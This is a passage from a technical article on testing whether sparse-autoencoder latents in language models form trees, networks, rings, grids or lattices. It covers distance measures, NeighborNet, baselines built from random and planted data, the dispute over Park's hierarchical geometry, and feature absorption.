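A rule for matching dictionaries of different widths must allow partial matches, because one broad latent may correspond to several narrow ones. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a weight proportional to its energy, then find the most efficient way to move all the weight from one dictionary to the other. In one pair of SAEs, two latents both fired mainly on "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight, a difference that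 a one-to-one match would hide. One useful check on a tree is whether the narrow latents that correspond to one broad latent form a single group.

It is safer to match features across layers by their activations on the same tokens, since the model can represent a concept in a different direction at each layer. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so good matches between its layers may partly reflect the shared seed.

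If many latents have no match, a researcher can build both trees from the matched latents alone and report what share of latents matched. The result then covers only a favourable selection of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents fired more than twice as often as unstable ones, and that descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. But Paulo and Belrose found clear explanations for many unmatched latents, so unmatched latents are not all noise.

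The unmatched latents may still share a structure that pairwise matching misses. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents' directions span similar regions of the activation space in different runs, although the individual directions differ. Each SAE seems to divide the same region differently. If so, the branches among these latents are arbitrary, and comparing the regions makes more sense than comparing the branches.

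A different design uses a fixed list of concepts as tips, which avoids matching latents between dictionaries. The researcher collects texts about each concept and averages the latents' activations over them. Distances between these averages do not depend on how the latents are numbered, so the researcher can compare any two dictionaries. The resulting trees show how the dictionaries group the concepts, but they do not include individual latents.

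When latents are the tips, the choice of similarity for matching affects the comparison of trees. If every matched pair has a decoder cosine close to 1, the decoder distances in the two dictionaries are almost equal, so trees built from them will be almost the same and their agreement adds little evidence beyond the match itself. Agreement between trees built from activations would be more informative. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the output, alongside how many have a high decoder cosine.

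### Measuring how much two trees differ

The Robinson–Foulds distance is the number of groups that occur in only one of two trees. For unrooted trees, it counts splits instead. A fully branching unrooted tree with n tips has n − 3 inner branches, so the distance between two of them is at most 2(n − 3).

One misplaced latent can produce this maximum distance. Suppose 100 latents branch off a single line one after another, and the second tree is the same except that the first latent has moved to the far end. All 97 inner splits change, so the distance is 194 out of 194.

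The quartet distance is the share of four-tip sets (quartets) that the two trees group differently. Moving one of 100 latents can affect only the 4% of quartets that contain it, so this measure is better for trees with a few unstable latents. Unrelated trees have a distance of about two thirds, because each quartet has three possible groupings and the trees agree by chance on about a third of quartets.

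### Compatible splits and split networks

A tree contains only compatible splits. Each side of one split can share latents with each side of another, which gives four possible overlaps. The splits are compatible if any of these overlaps is empty. This is the four-gamete test applied to latents instead of tokens. When distances support two incompatible splits, a tree must omit one, but a split network can show both.

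In a split network, each split is a set of parallel lines whose length is the split's weight. Removing those lines separates the network into the split's two groups. The shortest path between two latents consists of one line from each split that separates them, so its length is the sum of those splits' weights. A split that is compatible with all the others needs only one line, as in a tree. Two incompatible splits form a box whose side lengths are their weights.

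Split decomposition, which Bandelt and Dress introduced in 1992, uses quartets to decide which splits to keep. For a split A|B, take two latents a and a′ from A and two latents b and b′ from B. The quartet's support for the split is half the difference between the largest of the three sums and D(a, a′) + D(b, b′). The split's weight is the lowest support among these quartets, and the method keeps the split if its weight is above zero. One noisy quartet can therefore eliminate a real split, so the network tends to collapse towards a star when there are many latents.

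NeighborNet is less sensitive to a single quartet. Bryant and Huson (2023) describe its three steps in *NeighborNet*. It first arranges the tips in a circle, using a rule like neighbour joining's except that it links tips into chains instead of merging them. It then considers every split that a straight cut through the circle can make, and uses least squares to find the non-negative weights that best reproduce the distances. Finally, it draws the network.

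If the distances form a tree metric, NeighborNet returns that tree. *Consistency of the Neighbor-Net Algorithm* (Bryant, Moulton and Spillner, 2007) proves that NeighborNet's output also stays close to a tree when a tree fits the data well. Unlike a tree-building method, NeighborNet can therefore provide evidence against a tree.

Software is no longer much of an obstacle. *Fast-nnt* (Newell and McMaster, 2026) presents a version for R and Python that accepts any symmetric distance table and handles 3,333 tips in about 148 seconds. A drawing with thousands of tips would be hard to read, though, so it is better to analyze a family of latents than a whole dictionary.

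### A latent with two parents

Suppose we add "deceptive flattery" to the five latents. Its direction contains the part that the deception latents share, with a squared length of 3, and the part that "compliments" and "wedding toast" share, with a squared length of 1. It also has a part of its own with a squared length of 2. All parts are perpendicular, so each squared distance is the sum of the parts that the two latents do not share:

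| Distance from "deceptive flattery" to | Parts not shared | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1 + 2 + 1 | 4 |
| Forged invoice | 1 + 2 + 6 | 9 |
| Compliments | 3 + 2 + 1 | 6 |
| Wedding toast | 3 + 2 + 6 | 11 |
| Polynomial | 3 + 1 + 2 + 5 | 11 |

The deception part separates "lying", "forged invoice" and "deceptive flattery" from the other three latents. The flattery part separates "compliments", "wedding toast" and "deceptive flattery" from the rest. These two splits are incompatible because none of the four overlaps between their sides is empty. One overlap contains "deceptive flattery", one contains "lying" and "forged invoice", one contains "compliments" and "wedding toast", and one contains "polynomial".

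NeighborNet can arrange the latents in the order "lying", "forged invoice", "deceptive flattery", "compliments", "wedding toast", "polynomial". This order keeps both groups of three consecutive, and the network reproduces every distance exactly. The network contains one box with sides of 3 and 1, and each of the four overlaps attaches to its own corner. The path from "lying" to "deceptive flattery" follows a branch of length 1, a side of the box of length 1 and a branch of length 2, for a total distance of 4.

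The quartet of "lying", "deceptive flattery", "compliments" and "polynomial" has the sums 11, 15 and 17. The sides of the box are 3 and 1, which are half the differences between the largest sum and the other two. The quartet score is 2/6, or 0.33.

Neighbour joining, in contrast, groups "deceptive flattery" with the deception latents because the deception split is longer, and it drops the flattery split. The tree still has a cophenetic correlation of 0.993, so a tree can fit very well and yet omit one of a latent's two parents. For an audit of flattery, that omission could matter more than the overall fit.

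### Limits of a split network

*Tracing contact and migration in pre-Bantu Southern Africa through lexical borrowing* presents a NeighborNet that separates three language families, with boxes in the centre that reflect their shared vocabulary. That interpretation draws on knowledge of how languages borrow words, because a box alone shows only that the distances support incompatible splits. A box among latents has the same possible causes as a conflict in the nesting test, and the tokens on which the latents fire help to distinguish those causes.

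Small boxes are especially likely to be noise, because least squares gives some weight to splits that fit random errors. The language study removes splits with a weight below 0.005. The right cut-off depends on the scale of the distances, so a better filter for latents is to rebuild the network from resampled documents or retrained SAEs and keep the splits that recur.

NeighborNet can also miss real conflict, because it considers only splits that fit one circular order. Twenty latents have 524,287 possible splits, of which a circular order allows 190. Suppose eight latents cover every combination of two topics, two languages and two tones. Each split cuts the circle in two places, so the topic, language and tone splits together divide it into at most six arcs, but the eight combinations need eight. No circular order can show all three splits, so NeighborNet has to distort or omit at least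 one.

Poor fit can reveal such omissions. Bryant and Huson measure it as

fit = 1 − Σ(D − P)² / ΣD²

where P is the distance in the network. They report that the fit is usually above 90% for biological sequences, and warn that Euclidean distances are poorly suited to the method. Squared distances are a better choice under the perpendicular model, where they are exact sums of split weights. But 90% is far too lenient for latents, since a plain star fits random directions in 2,304 dimensions to more than 99.9%.

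A good fit to a tree does not rule out several parents either. *Behind Every Great Tree is a Great (Phylogenetic) Network* (Hendriksen, 2017) studies species whose genes follow different trees, and defines the distance between two species as the weighted average of their distances in those trees. Hendriksen proves that for every tree with at least four tips, some network with real mergers gives the same distances. For example, suppose there are four tips, half of the genes support one grouping, and a quarter support each of the other two, with equal branch lengths throughout. The effects of the two minority groupings cancel, and the average distances fit the majority tree exactly. Latents whose relationships vary between contexts could also have average distances that fit a tree.

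The network also has no root, so it doesn't show which latent has two parents. In the example, "polynomial" is at the corner that contains neither concept. If the root is there, "deceptive flattery" has two parents, but if the root is at the opposite corner, "polynomial" does. *Characterization of phylogenetic networks with NetTest* notes that some inner nodes of a split network don't represent ancestors, so a corner doesn't have to correspond to a parent concept.

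Biologists often find the root of a tree by adding an outgroup, a species known to lie outside the group under study. If decoder directions keep their original lengths, the origin can serve as the outgroup. Its squared distance to each latent is the latent's squared length, and under the perpendicular model the origin attaches at the root. Otherwise, the nesting test has to be used to determine which way along the tree runs from general to specific.

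### Counting surplus parents

Once arrows lead from general latents to specific ones, a single number measures how far the network is from a tree:

surplus parents = edges − nodes + 1

In a rooted tree, every node except the root has one incoming edge, so the tree has one fewer edge than nodes and the count is 0. Each additional parent adds one edge and raises the count by 1, so a latent with three parents contributes 2.

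Suppose the example has a root with three children: "deception", "flattery" and "polynomial". "Deception" has the children "lying", "forged invoice" and "deceptive flattery". "Flattery" has the children "compliments", "wedding toast" and "deceptive flattery". There are nine nodes and nine edges, so the number of surplus parents is 9 − 9 + 1 = 1.

The formula works only for a single root. A real dictionary may have many latents without a parent, each of which counts as a root. With k roots, the number of surplus parents is edges − nodes + k. The original formula would undercount surplus parents by k − 1, which could hide real ones or even give a negative number.

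Redundant edges also need to be removed before counting parents. If "mathematics" covers "algebra" and "algebra" covers "quadratic", then "mathematics" covers "quadratic" too. Drawing all three arrows gives "quadratic" a second parent even though the groups are perfectly nested. Steel's construction avoids this by drawing an arrow from one group to another only if no third group lies between them. Near-duplicate latents cause a similar error, since two copies of "mathematics" would both become parents of "algebra". A researcher should merge such duplicates before counting.

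The number of surplus parents depends on the threshold for accepting a parent, and larger dictionaries have more potential surplus parents. The count is therefore best reported per non-root latent, at several thresholds. It also requires analysing the whole set, because a latent's second parent may belong to another family, and adding up counts from small families can miss it.

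## Comparing the scores with known structures

Gray and colleagues measured a mean quartet score of 0.41 for Polynesian vocabulary. Seven points spaced evenly around a circle have the same score, although a circle has no hierarchy. A score is evidence for a tree only if it is common in data with a tree and rare in data without one. To check this, a researcher has to run the same analysis on data whose structure is known.

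### Why high-dimensional data look hierarchical

An ultrametric is a tree metric in which every tip is equally far from the root, as average-linkage clustering assumes. Among any three items, the two largest distances are equal, so every triangle is either equilateral or isosceles with a short base. Murtagh (2008), in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data*, sampled 300 triangles from 100 random points and counted a triangle as ultrametric if its two larger angles differed by at most about two degrees. These are the shares for points spread uniformly:

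| Dimensions | Isosceles with a short base | Equilateral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

This happens because distances become relatively more equal as dimensions are added. If each coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1, the distance between two points in d dimensions averages about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1 for any d. That is 6.3 ± 1 in 20 dimensions and 200 ± 1 in 20,000.

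Murtagh concludes that very high-dimensional data have a simple, hierarchical structure, but allows that the hierarchy may be trivial. It is trivial for random points, because the triangles they form are close to equilateral, which gives a star tree. With two clusters of 100 points in 20,000 dimensions, 74% of triangles were isosceles with a short base, close to the 75% of random triangles that have corners in both clusters. Clustered points can therefore be distinguished from random ones by the share of isosceles triangles, but not by the total share that pass Murtagh's test, which also counts equilateral triangles. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, well over 80% of triangles among random directions would probably pass.

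Sparse activations produce the same misleading result, because rare latents can form a perfect star when the text sample is too small for any two of them to fire together.

### Baselines without a hierarchy

The calculation for random directions assumed that all directions are equally likely. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, which makes chance similarities larger. If λ stands for the variance along each principal axis, the typical size of the cosine between two random directions is about

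√(Σλ²) / Σλ

With equal variances in 2,304 dimensions, this is 0.02. If 100 axes shared all the variance equally, it would be 0.1.

A fair set of random directions should have the same uneven variance as the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) estimate the covariance of the activations from 100,000 tokens, draw vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and scale them to length 1. If real latents score no better than these vectors, the uneven variance is enough to explain their score. A hierarchy could still be present, because it would also shape the covariance. Nava and Wyart show that in word embeddings the leading principal components separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, before finer ones. Matching the covariance may therefore give the baseline some of the signal that the test is meant to detect.

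For activation patterns, the simplest baseline shuffles each latent's activations across tokens, independently of the other latents. Every latent keeps its firing rate and range of strengths, but any relation between latents disappears. Nesting that survives the shuffle comes from firing rates alone. The shuffle also changes the number of active latents per token, which many SAEs fix in advance. A stricter version repeatedly picks two tokens and two latents, where one latent fires on only the first token and the other on only the second, and swaps which token each latent fires on. This preserves both the firing rates and the number of active latents per token.

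*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, uses a null of this general kind to decide which latents are related. The paper first screens for candidate pairs, then predicts each latent's activation from those of its candidates with LASSO, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. A link between two latents means that one helps predict the other even after accounting for the remaining candidates. Resampling sets the threshold for accepting a link. On web text and a set of biosecurity questions, the resulting graphs were sparse, stable and modular, and neither decoder cosines nor raw correlations explained them well.

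*Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* describes a similar procedure in more detail. It took 30 samples of activations from an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 27B, and paired each sample with a version in which every latent was shuffled separately. The null column gives the number of links expected by chance:

| Samples in which a link appears | Links observed | Links expected from shuffled data | Estimated false share |
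|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |

Almost all links that appeared in only one sample could be due to chance, but requiring a second appearance removed most of the false ones. The same count works for the splits in a network, which can be rebuilt from 30 samples of documents and 30 shuffled copies, keeping only the splits that recur more often in the samples than in the copies. Shuffling single tokens is a lenient null because it breaks up documents, so two latents can pass the test merely because both fire in legal texts. Shifting each latent's activations along the text by a random amount would preserve runs of consecutive activations and give a stricter test. A modular graph of links is not enough to show a hierarchy, since separate modules with no order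 among them would produce the same graph.

An SAE trained on an untrained language model shows how much structure comes from the text and the network's design. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, keeping the original token embeddings in one version and replacing them too in another. In many settings, automatically generated descriptions of latents predicted where they fire about as well for the random models as for the trained ones.

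In random models, however, the latents tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens and, unlike latents in trained models, did not become less token-specific in later layers. Single-token latents are disjoint, so this baseline should contain few nested pairs. Distances between decoder directions could still form a tree, because the original embeddings already place related words near each other. A tree that appears only when the random model keeps those embeddings reflects word similarities that the rest of the network passed along.

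Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. For finding known concepts with a few latents, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. When the decoder is frozen at random values, its directions are all about equally far apart, so their distances form a noisy star tree. Activation patterns could still be nested, and if they are as nested as in an ordinary SAE, the ordinary SAE's learned directions did not contribute to its nesting.

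### Planted trees and networks

The baselines above show how often the analysis finds a hierarchy that isn't there, and we can plant known hierarchies to measure how often it misses them. In a planted tree, each child feature's direction is its parent's direction plus a perpendicular component, and the child fires only when its parent does. The firing rates, the number of active features and the noise should match the real data, since a tree with large, frequent and noiseless features would be too easy to find.

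It is best to score the planted directions before training an SAE on artificial activations made from them. If the scores are good for the original directions but poor after training, the SAE has lost the tree. Korznikov and colleagues found large losses on artificial data. They planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and firing rates between 0.0003% and 6%. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, even though each design explained 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Specific concepts are rarer than their parents, so an SAE would probably lose the lowest level of a planted tree first.

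The hierarchical SAE that Muchane and colleagues designed provides a less demanding check of the software. Its design guarantees nesting, so the nesting test should find perfect coverage on any language model, trained or not, and this result would not be evidence about the model. Lower coverage would indicate a mistake in the code.

To plant a network, the researcher gives a known share of latents a second parent. Suppose that 95% of planted trees have a mean quartet score below some threshold, and that networks exceed it in 30% of runs when 5% of latents have two parents and in 90% of runs when 20% do. The 30% and 90% are the test's power against those two shares. If a real dictionary scores below the threshold, that is good evidence against a share of 20% but very little evidence against a share of 5%. Reporting the dictionary as a tree without that qualification would be a mistake.

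A test can have low power even when it samples many quartets. Suppose that one of 1,000 latents has two parents and shares one part of its direction with ten latents and another part with ten others. A quartet reveals the conflict only if it contains that latent, one latent from each group of ten, and an outsider. Of the 166 million quartets that contain the latent, 10 × 10 × 979 = 97,900 qualify, or about one in 1,700. In a random sample of 100,000 quartets, about 400 contain the latent, and most likely none of them reveals the conflict.

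The researcher can instead choose quartets with the informative composition on purpose. Selecting for conflict also turns up more conflict by chance, so the planted trees have to go through the same search before their scores can serve as a threshold. It also helps to check whether the latents with the highest individual scores are the planted ones.

### The dispute over Park's geometry

The best-known claim of hierarchical geometry was challenged over these baselines. Park and colleagues found that the difference between the child and parent vectors is perpendicular to the parent vector, but *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* found the same for nonsensical categories and for an untrained model. In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to a new version that included them.

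One new baseline assigns each child a random parent. The cosine between the parent and the difference (child minus parent) is then far from 0, and Park and colleagues take this as a sign that high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. That inference is weak because random vectors would also give a cosine far from 0. If the parent and child vectors are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the difference is −0.71.

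Shuffling the vectors among the words is more informative. A shuffled child category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent the same three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The difference between the child and parent vectors was still perpendicular to the parent vector. Simple averages show why. Suppose all the words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a parent's vector is the average over its N words. Its inner product with itself is 1/N, and so is its inner product with the average over any subset of those words. The difference is therefore perpendicular to the parent for every nested pair of categories, whether or not the categories are meaningful.

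Park and colleagues then broke the link by estimating each vector from a separate random 70% of its words. Only about 70% of the child's sampled words now appear in the parent's sample, and for perpendicular word vectors the cosine becomes

−0.3 / √(N/n − 0.4)

where n is the number of words in the child. For parents two or three times as large as their children, this is −0.24 or −0.19. Park and colleagues found that the shuffled vectors lost their orthogonality in this test, and they describe a cosine of −0.2 as far from trivial in such a space. The real vectors kept theirs.

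This answers the objection that the result is only a by-product of high dimension, but it establishes a narrower claim than the original. Orthogonality survives separate sampling if the words in a category share a direction, because any large sample of them then has nearly the same average. Text statistics can produce that shared direction, as Nava and Wyart's model based on co-occurrence shows.

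Similarity between siblings is better evidence for a tree test than orthogonality. Park and colleagues found substantial cosine similarities between related categories such as "mammal" and "bird". After shuffling, siblings were nearly perpendicular, although parents and children still resembled each other because they shared words. Therefore, when the parents are left out, only the shuffled categories form a star.

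Park also disputed the critique's example of joy and sadness because its plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, the cosine between them was 0.22. The cosine between "sadness" and the difference of the two vectors was 0.68, so the difference is not perpendicular to "sadness". The finding about untrained models does not depend on this example.

Park and colleagues also added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the model's final activation. On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and lowered those of reptile words over mammal words by only 0.06, though with a standard deviation of 1.2 across individual word pairs. The model scores words by inner products at this step, so the size of the change depends only on the vectors and is the same in any context. The experiment therefore measures the same geometry in another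 way and does not show that earlier layers use the hierarchy.

The method also cannot be used on most SAEs. Park and colleagues say their whitening works only for the final layer, whereas many SAEs use activations from middle layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method cannot handle concepts longer than one token, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player".

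### Rings

Language models arrange some concepts in regular shapes other than trees, so random points and trees are not the only alternatives. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, a research post by a company that studies how AI models work internally, lists circles for days of the week, months and colours, and helices for numbers. According to *Feature Manifolds*, Engels and colleagues found the circle for days by clustering SAE latents with similar directions, and it is unclear why this method does not find more such shapes. Circles may therefore be uncommon, but a family of calendar latents is an obvious place to expect one.

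If the distance between two days is the smallest number of steps between them around the week, Monday to Thursday form a straight line. A straight line is a tree, so their quartet score is 0. Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday are spread around the whole circle. The three ways of splitting them into pairs give distance sums of 3, 4 and 6, so the score is (6 − 4)/(6 − 3) = 0.67. The mean over all 35 quartets is 0.38. It is 0.41 if the distances are instead squared straight-line distances between seven evenly spaced points on a circle.

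A split network can display a ring well. If NeighborNet puts the days in order, it can reproduce the plain distances between them exactly. The network then has overlapping boxes all the way round and no long inner branch. Squared distances fit less well because each day lies so nearly between its neighbours that its own branch would need a negative length, −0.47. This problem goes away if each day's direction has a large enough component that the other days don't share.

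### Surfaces cut into pieces

Some concepts vary continuously, and an SAE has to cover them with separate latents. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* uses artificial data to distinguish three ways this can happen. In shattering, each latent covers one small spot. In compact capture, a few latents serve as coordinate axes for the whole shape. In dilution, latents cover regions of different sizes that partly overlap. Goodfire observed dilution in real models. In one example, a latent for cold weather fires at one end of a temperature scale and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found a similar case in which latents for "some of" and "all of" fire together in varying proportions for phrases in between, such as "many of" and "almost all of".

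Shattered latents are disjoint, so they form a star when compared by their activations. Compact capture can give the opposite result. For example, capturing a circle's two axes takes four non-negative latents, which point east, west, north and south. The squared distances between these directions give sums of 4, 4 and 8, so the quartet score is 1. In the nesting test, diluted latents conflict with their neighbours and are disjoint from distant latents.

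A straight line of latents is a tree by plain distances, but not by squared ones. If four latents are separated by gaps of p, q and r, their score with squared distances is

pr / ((p + q)(q + r))

The score is 1/4 when points on the line are equally spaced and averages π²/3 − 3, or about 0.29, when their positions are random. A hierarchy made of perpendicular parts shows the opposite pattern, so comparing the two distances helps distinguish a scale from a hierarchy. A curve that keeps bending into new dimensions is harder to detect, because its squared distances can also add up along its length. The resulting tree is a single row of latents with short side branches, and a researcher who looks only at its score would miss that it is a scale.

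On a two-dimensional surface, four latents in a row score as they would on a line, and four at the corners of a square patch score 1. A split network can show a simple row, but it has to leave out some of the conflict among latents on a surface.

Surfaces can also look like refinement. If a narrow dictionary divides a temperature scale into four pieces and a wider one divides each piece in two, the latents form a perfect binary tree even though temperature has no branches. Because these divisions are arbitrary, retraining the SAE with another seed should move them, but it should not move the boundary between "algebra" and "geometry".

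### Grids and lattices

Concepts form a grid when their attributes can be combined freely, as gender and royalty can. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that some SAE features form "crystals" with parallelogram or trapezoid faces, like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". Nava and Wyart cite a theoretical argument that such parallelograms must occur if discrete attributes, such as gender, control which words appear together.

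Let the two sides of a parallelogram have squared lengths a and b, with a ≥ b. The three sums are 2b, 2a and 2(a + b) whatever the angle between the sides, so the quartet score is b/a. The score is 1 if both attributes matter equally and close to 0 if one dominates, in which case the grid looks like a tree.

Squared distances also provide a direct test for a grid, because

s₁ + s₂ − s₃ = ‖man − woman − king + queen‖²

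if the largest sum pairs "man" with "queen" and "woman" with "king". The right-hand side is the error in the analogy, and it is 0 only for a perfect parallelogram. Four unrelated directions of length 1 give 4. The test needs a high quartet score as well, because a tree with two very close pairs can also have a small value.

NeighborNet shows two topics in two languages as one box, but its circular order cannot represent the split that a third language adds. Larger grids of topics and languages therefore tend to have high scores for matched quartets but a poor network fit.

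A concept lattice can describe attributes that combine freely in some places and not in others. In formal concept analysis, the mathematical study of these lattices, a concept is a group of tokens paired with all the latents they share, where no token outside the group has all of those latents. The earlier table of five latents and eight tokens has eight concepts. There is one for each latent, one for the full set of tokens, one for the empty set, and one for *chien*, which falls under both "animals" and "French". If every pair of latents is nested or disjoint, n latents can produce at most n + 2 concepts, so the eighth concept comes from the conflict between "animals" and "French". Independent latents can produce up to 2ⁿ concepts.

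Every table has a concept lattice, so the useful measure is how many concepts the lattice contains compared with the lattices of a tree and a shuffled table. Shen and colleagues report an "appellant" latent with three parents, which suggests that trained SAEs contain some lattice-like structure. WordNet does too, since it gives some nouns several parents. To obtain a tree, Nava and Wyart kept one parent per noun, chosen to make the hierarchy as deep as possible, removed words that had several senses among the candidates, and sampled subtrees in which every parent had two children. Their results show that tree-like geometry is common among words selected this way, but cannot show how often a tree fails to fit.

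The scores for these idealised shapes overlap with one another and with those of random directions. All values are for squared distances:

| Structure | Mean quartet score | Mean deviation / largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tree | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions in 2,304 dimensions | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| Random points on a straight line | 0.29 | 0.033 |
| Seven points around a circle | 0.41 | 0.20 |
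| Two equal crossed attributes, four combinations | 1 | 0.50 |
| Three equal crossed attributes, eight combinations | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The eight combinations in the last row are the lattice of three independent latents. They are hard to distinguish from random directions by the quartet score alone, but their deviation is about 15 times as large.

### Choosing between trees and other forms

Psychologists faced a similar choice when they studied how people judge similarity. In *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982) generated artificial distances from either a plane or a tree and fitted both models to each set. The model that matched the source of the distances fitted better at every level of noise. They then fitted both models to about 20 published data sets, and one model was clearly better for most of them.

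The comparison is fair because the plane and tree models are about equally flexible. Placing n items in a plane takes 2n − 3 free coordinates, ignoring overall position and rotation, and a fully branching tree with n items has 2n − 3 branch lengths. Squared distances in a space with enough dimensions can reproduce any tree exactly, so asking whether latents form a tree or a space makes sense only if the space has few dimensions.

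Pruzansky and colleagues also found two signs of tree structure that do not require fitting a model. Distances on a tree tend to be negatively skewed because most pairs belong to different main branches and are far apart. On a balanced tree with eight tips and equal branches, 16 of the 28 pairs have the largest distance, and the skewness is −0.86. The distances between eight evenly spaced points on a line have a skewness of +0.58. The other sign is a large share of elongated triangles, whose middle side is closer in length to the longest side than to the shortest.

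*The Discovery of Structural Form* (Kemp and Tenenbaum, 2008) compares more forms at once, including chains, rings, trees and grids. The method treats each form as a rule for growing graphs. A graph scores higher if neighbouring items have similar properties, and lower if it has extra nodes. The best-scoring form was a tree for animals, a ring for colours and a chain for judges of the US Supreme Court. For latents, this would be a better final comparison than a tree test alone. But the method returns the best form on its list even if all of them fit badly, so it needs the random baselines too.

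### A positive control from biology

Planted data are only as realistic as the assumptions used to create them. Evo 2, an open model from the Arc Institute trained on DNA from all domains of life, is a real network whose structure can be checked against an independently built evolutionary tree. Goodfire compared the model's internal geometry with a published tree of more than 2,400 bacterial species, whose branch lengths come from differences in 120 genes.

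Goodfire sampled regions of each genome at random, because similar DNA would give similar activations whatever the model had learned. They averaged the activations at layer 24 of 32 over about 5% of each genome, linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, and measured distances along these links. Those distances rose roughly in line with distances on the known tree, except for the very largest, nearly all of which involved one unusual order of bacteria.

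Goodfire also trained a projection onto ten dimensions so that the angles between species would match their distances on the tree. The correlation was 0.98 for the species used in training and about 0.9 for whole branches held out of training. The held-out result is the better test, because the projection was trained on the correct distances for the other species.

This shows that a network can learn distances close to those of a real tree, but not that the distances satisfy the four-point condition. The correlation can be high even when a parent is missing, as it was for "deceptive flattery". A closer control would be to score quartets of species using the untransformed averages and count how often the smallest sum gives the grouping in the known tree. Guessing would be right a third of the time. If the method fails here, its failure on a language model is weak evidence against a hierarchy.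 Goodfire's analysis does not use an SAE, so a full control would also require training one on Evo 2 and repeating the test with its latents.

The co-occurrence problem has a counterpart in Evo 2. Goodfire could predict positions in the ten-dimensional space, with a correlation of about 0.9, from how often combinations of up to four DNA letters occur in each genome. Related species have similar frequencies, so the model may have learned a tree based on those similarities. Comparing the model's distances with distances computed directly from the frequencies would show how much the model adds.

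### Reading the results together

The table applies only if the analysis has recovered planted trees of similar size and noise. If it has not, the result is undecided regardless of the scores, and the next step is to use more text or a smaller family of latents.

| Pattern of results | Best-supported structure | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores match planted trees, inner branches are long, and the branches recur after retraining | Tree | Intervene on a parent and observe the model's behaviour |
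| Quartet score near 0.5, very small deviations, short inner branches | Star | Repeat with each concept's average activation in place of its decoder direction |
| An untrained model with the original embeddings gives the same tree | Word similarities in the embeddings | Randomise the embeddings, and compare with a tree built from word co-occurrence |
| A tree fits most latents, but a few have high scores and form recurring boxes | Network with some two-parent latents | Read the tokens where those latents fire, and score targeted quartets |
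| Nearly all latents have middling scores, and a circular network fits with no long inner branch | Ring | Plot the latents on their two main axes and check their order |
| Plain distances fit better than squared ones, and only neighbouring latents fire together | Scale or surface | Retrain with another seed and see whether the boundaries move |
| Matched quartets score near 1, analogy errors are small, and a circular network fits poorly | Grid | Predict the fourth corner for held-out concepts |
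| Many latents conflict, with more concepts than a tree allows but fewer than independent latents would give | Lattice | Find out which combinations never occur, and whether more text supplies them |

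## How feature splitting and absorption distort the test

In a hierarchy of concepts, every algebra token is also a mathematics token, so an SAE with one latent for each concept has to activate both. Training penalises active latents, and it can remove one of these activations by changing what the latents stand for. The changed dictionary reconstructs the model's activations equally well but gives different results in most of the tests described so far.

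### Why training favours absorption

Let w₁ be the direction of a parent feature and w₂ the direction that its child adds. Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. Suppose 50% of tokens have neither feature, 30% have only the parent and 20% have both. The model's activation is then 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂, respectively.

A faithful dictionary has the decoder directions w₁ and w₂. One latent fires on the 30% of tokens with only the parent, and two fire on the 20% with both, so the average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 active latents per token. An absorbed dictionary has the decoder directions w₁ and w₁ + w₂. Its parent latent does not fire when the child is present, because the child latent's direction already includes w₁. The average falls to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct every activation perfectly, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower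 for the absorbed dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily between the faithful dictionary and the fully absorbed one. They give the parent latent the encoder direction w₁ − δw₂ and the child latent the decoder direction w₂ + δw₁, where δ runs from 0 (faithful) to 1 (fully absorbed). On a token with both features, the parent latent's activation is 1 − δ and the child latent's is 1. The average sum of activations, which many SAEs penalise, is therefore 0.3 + 0.2(2 − δ) = 0.7 − 0.2δ.

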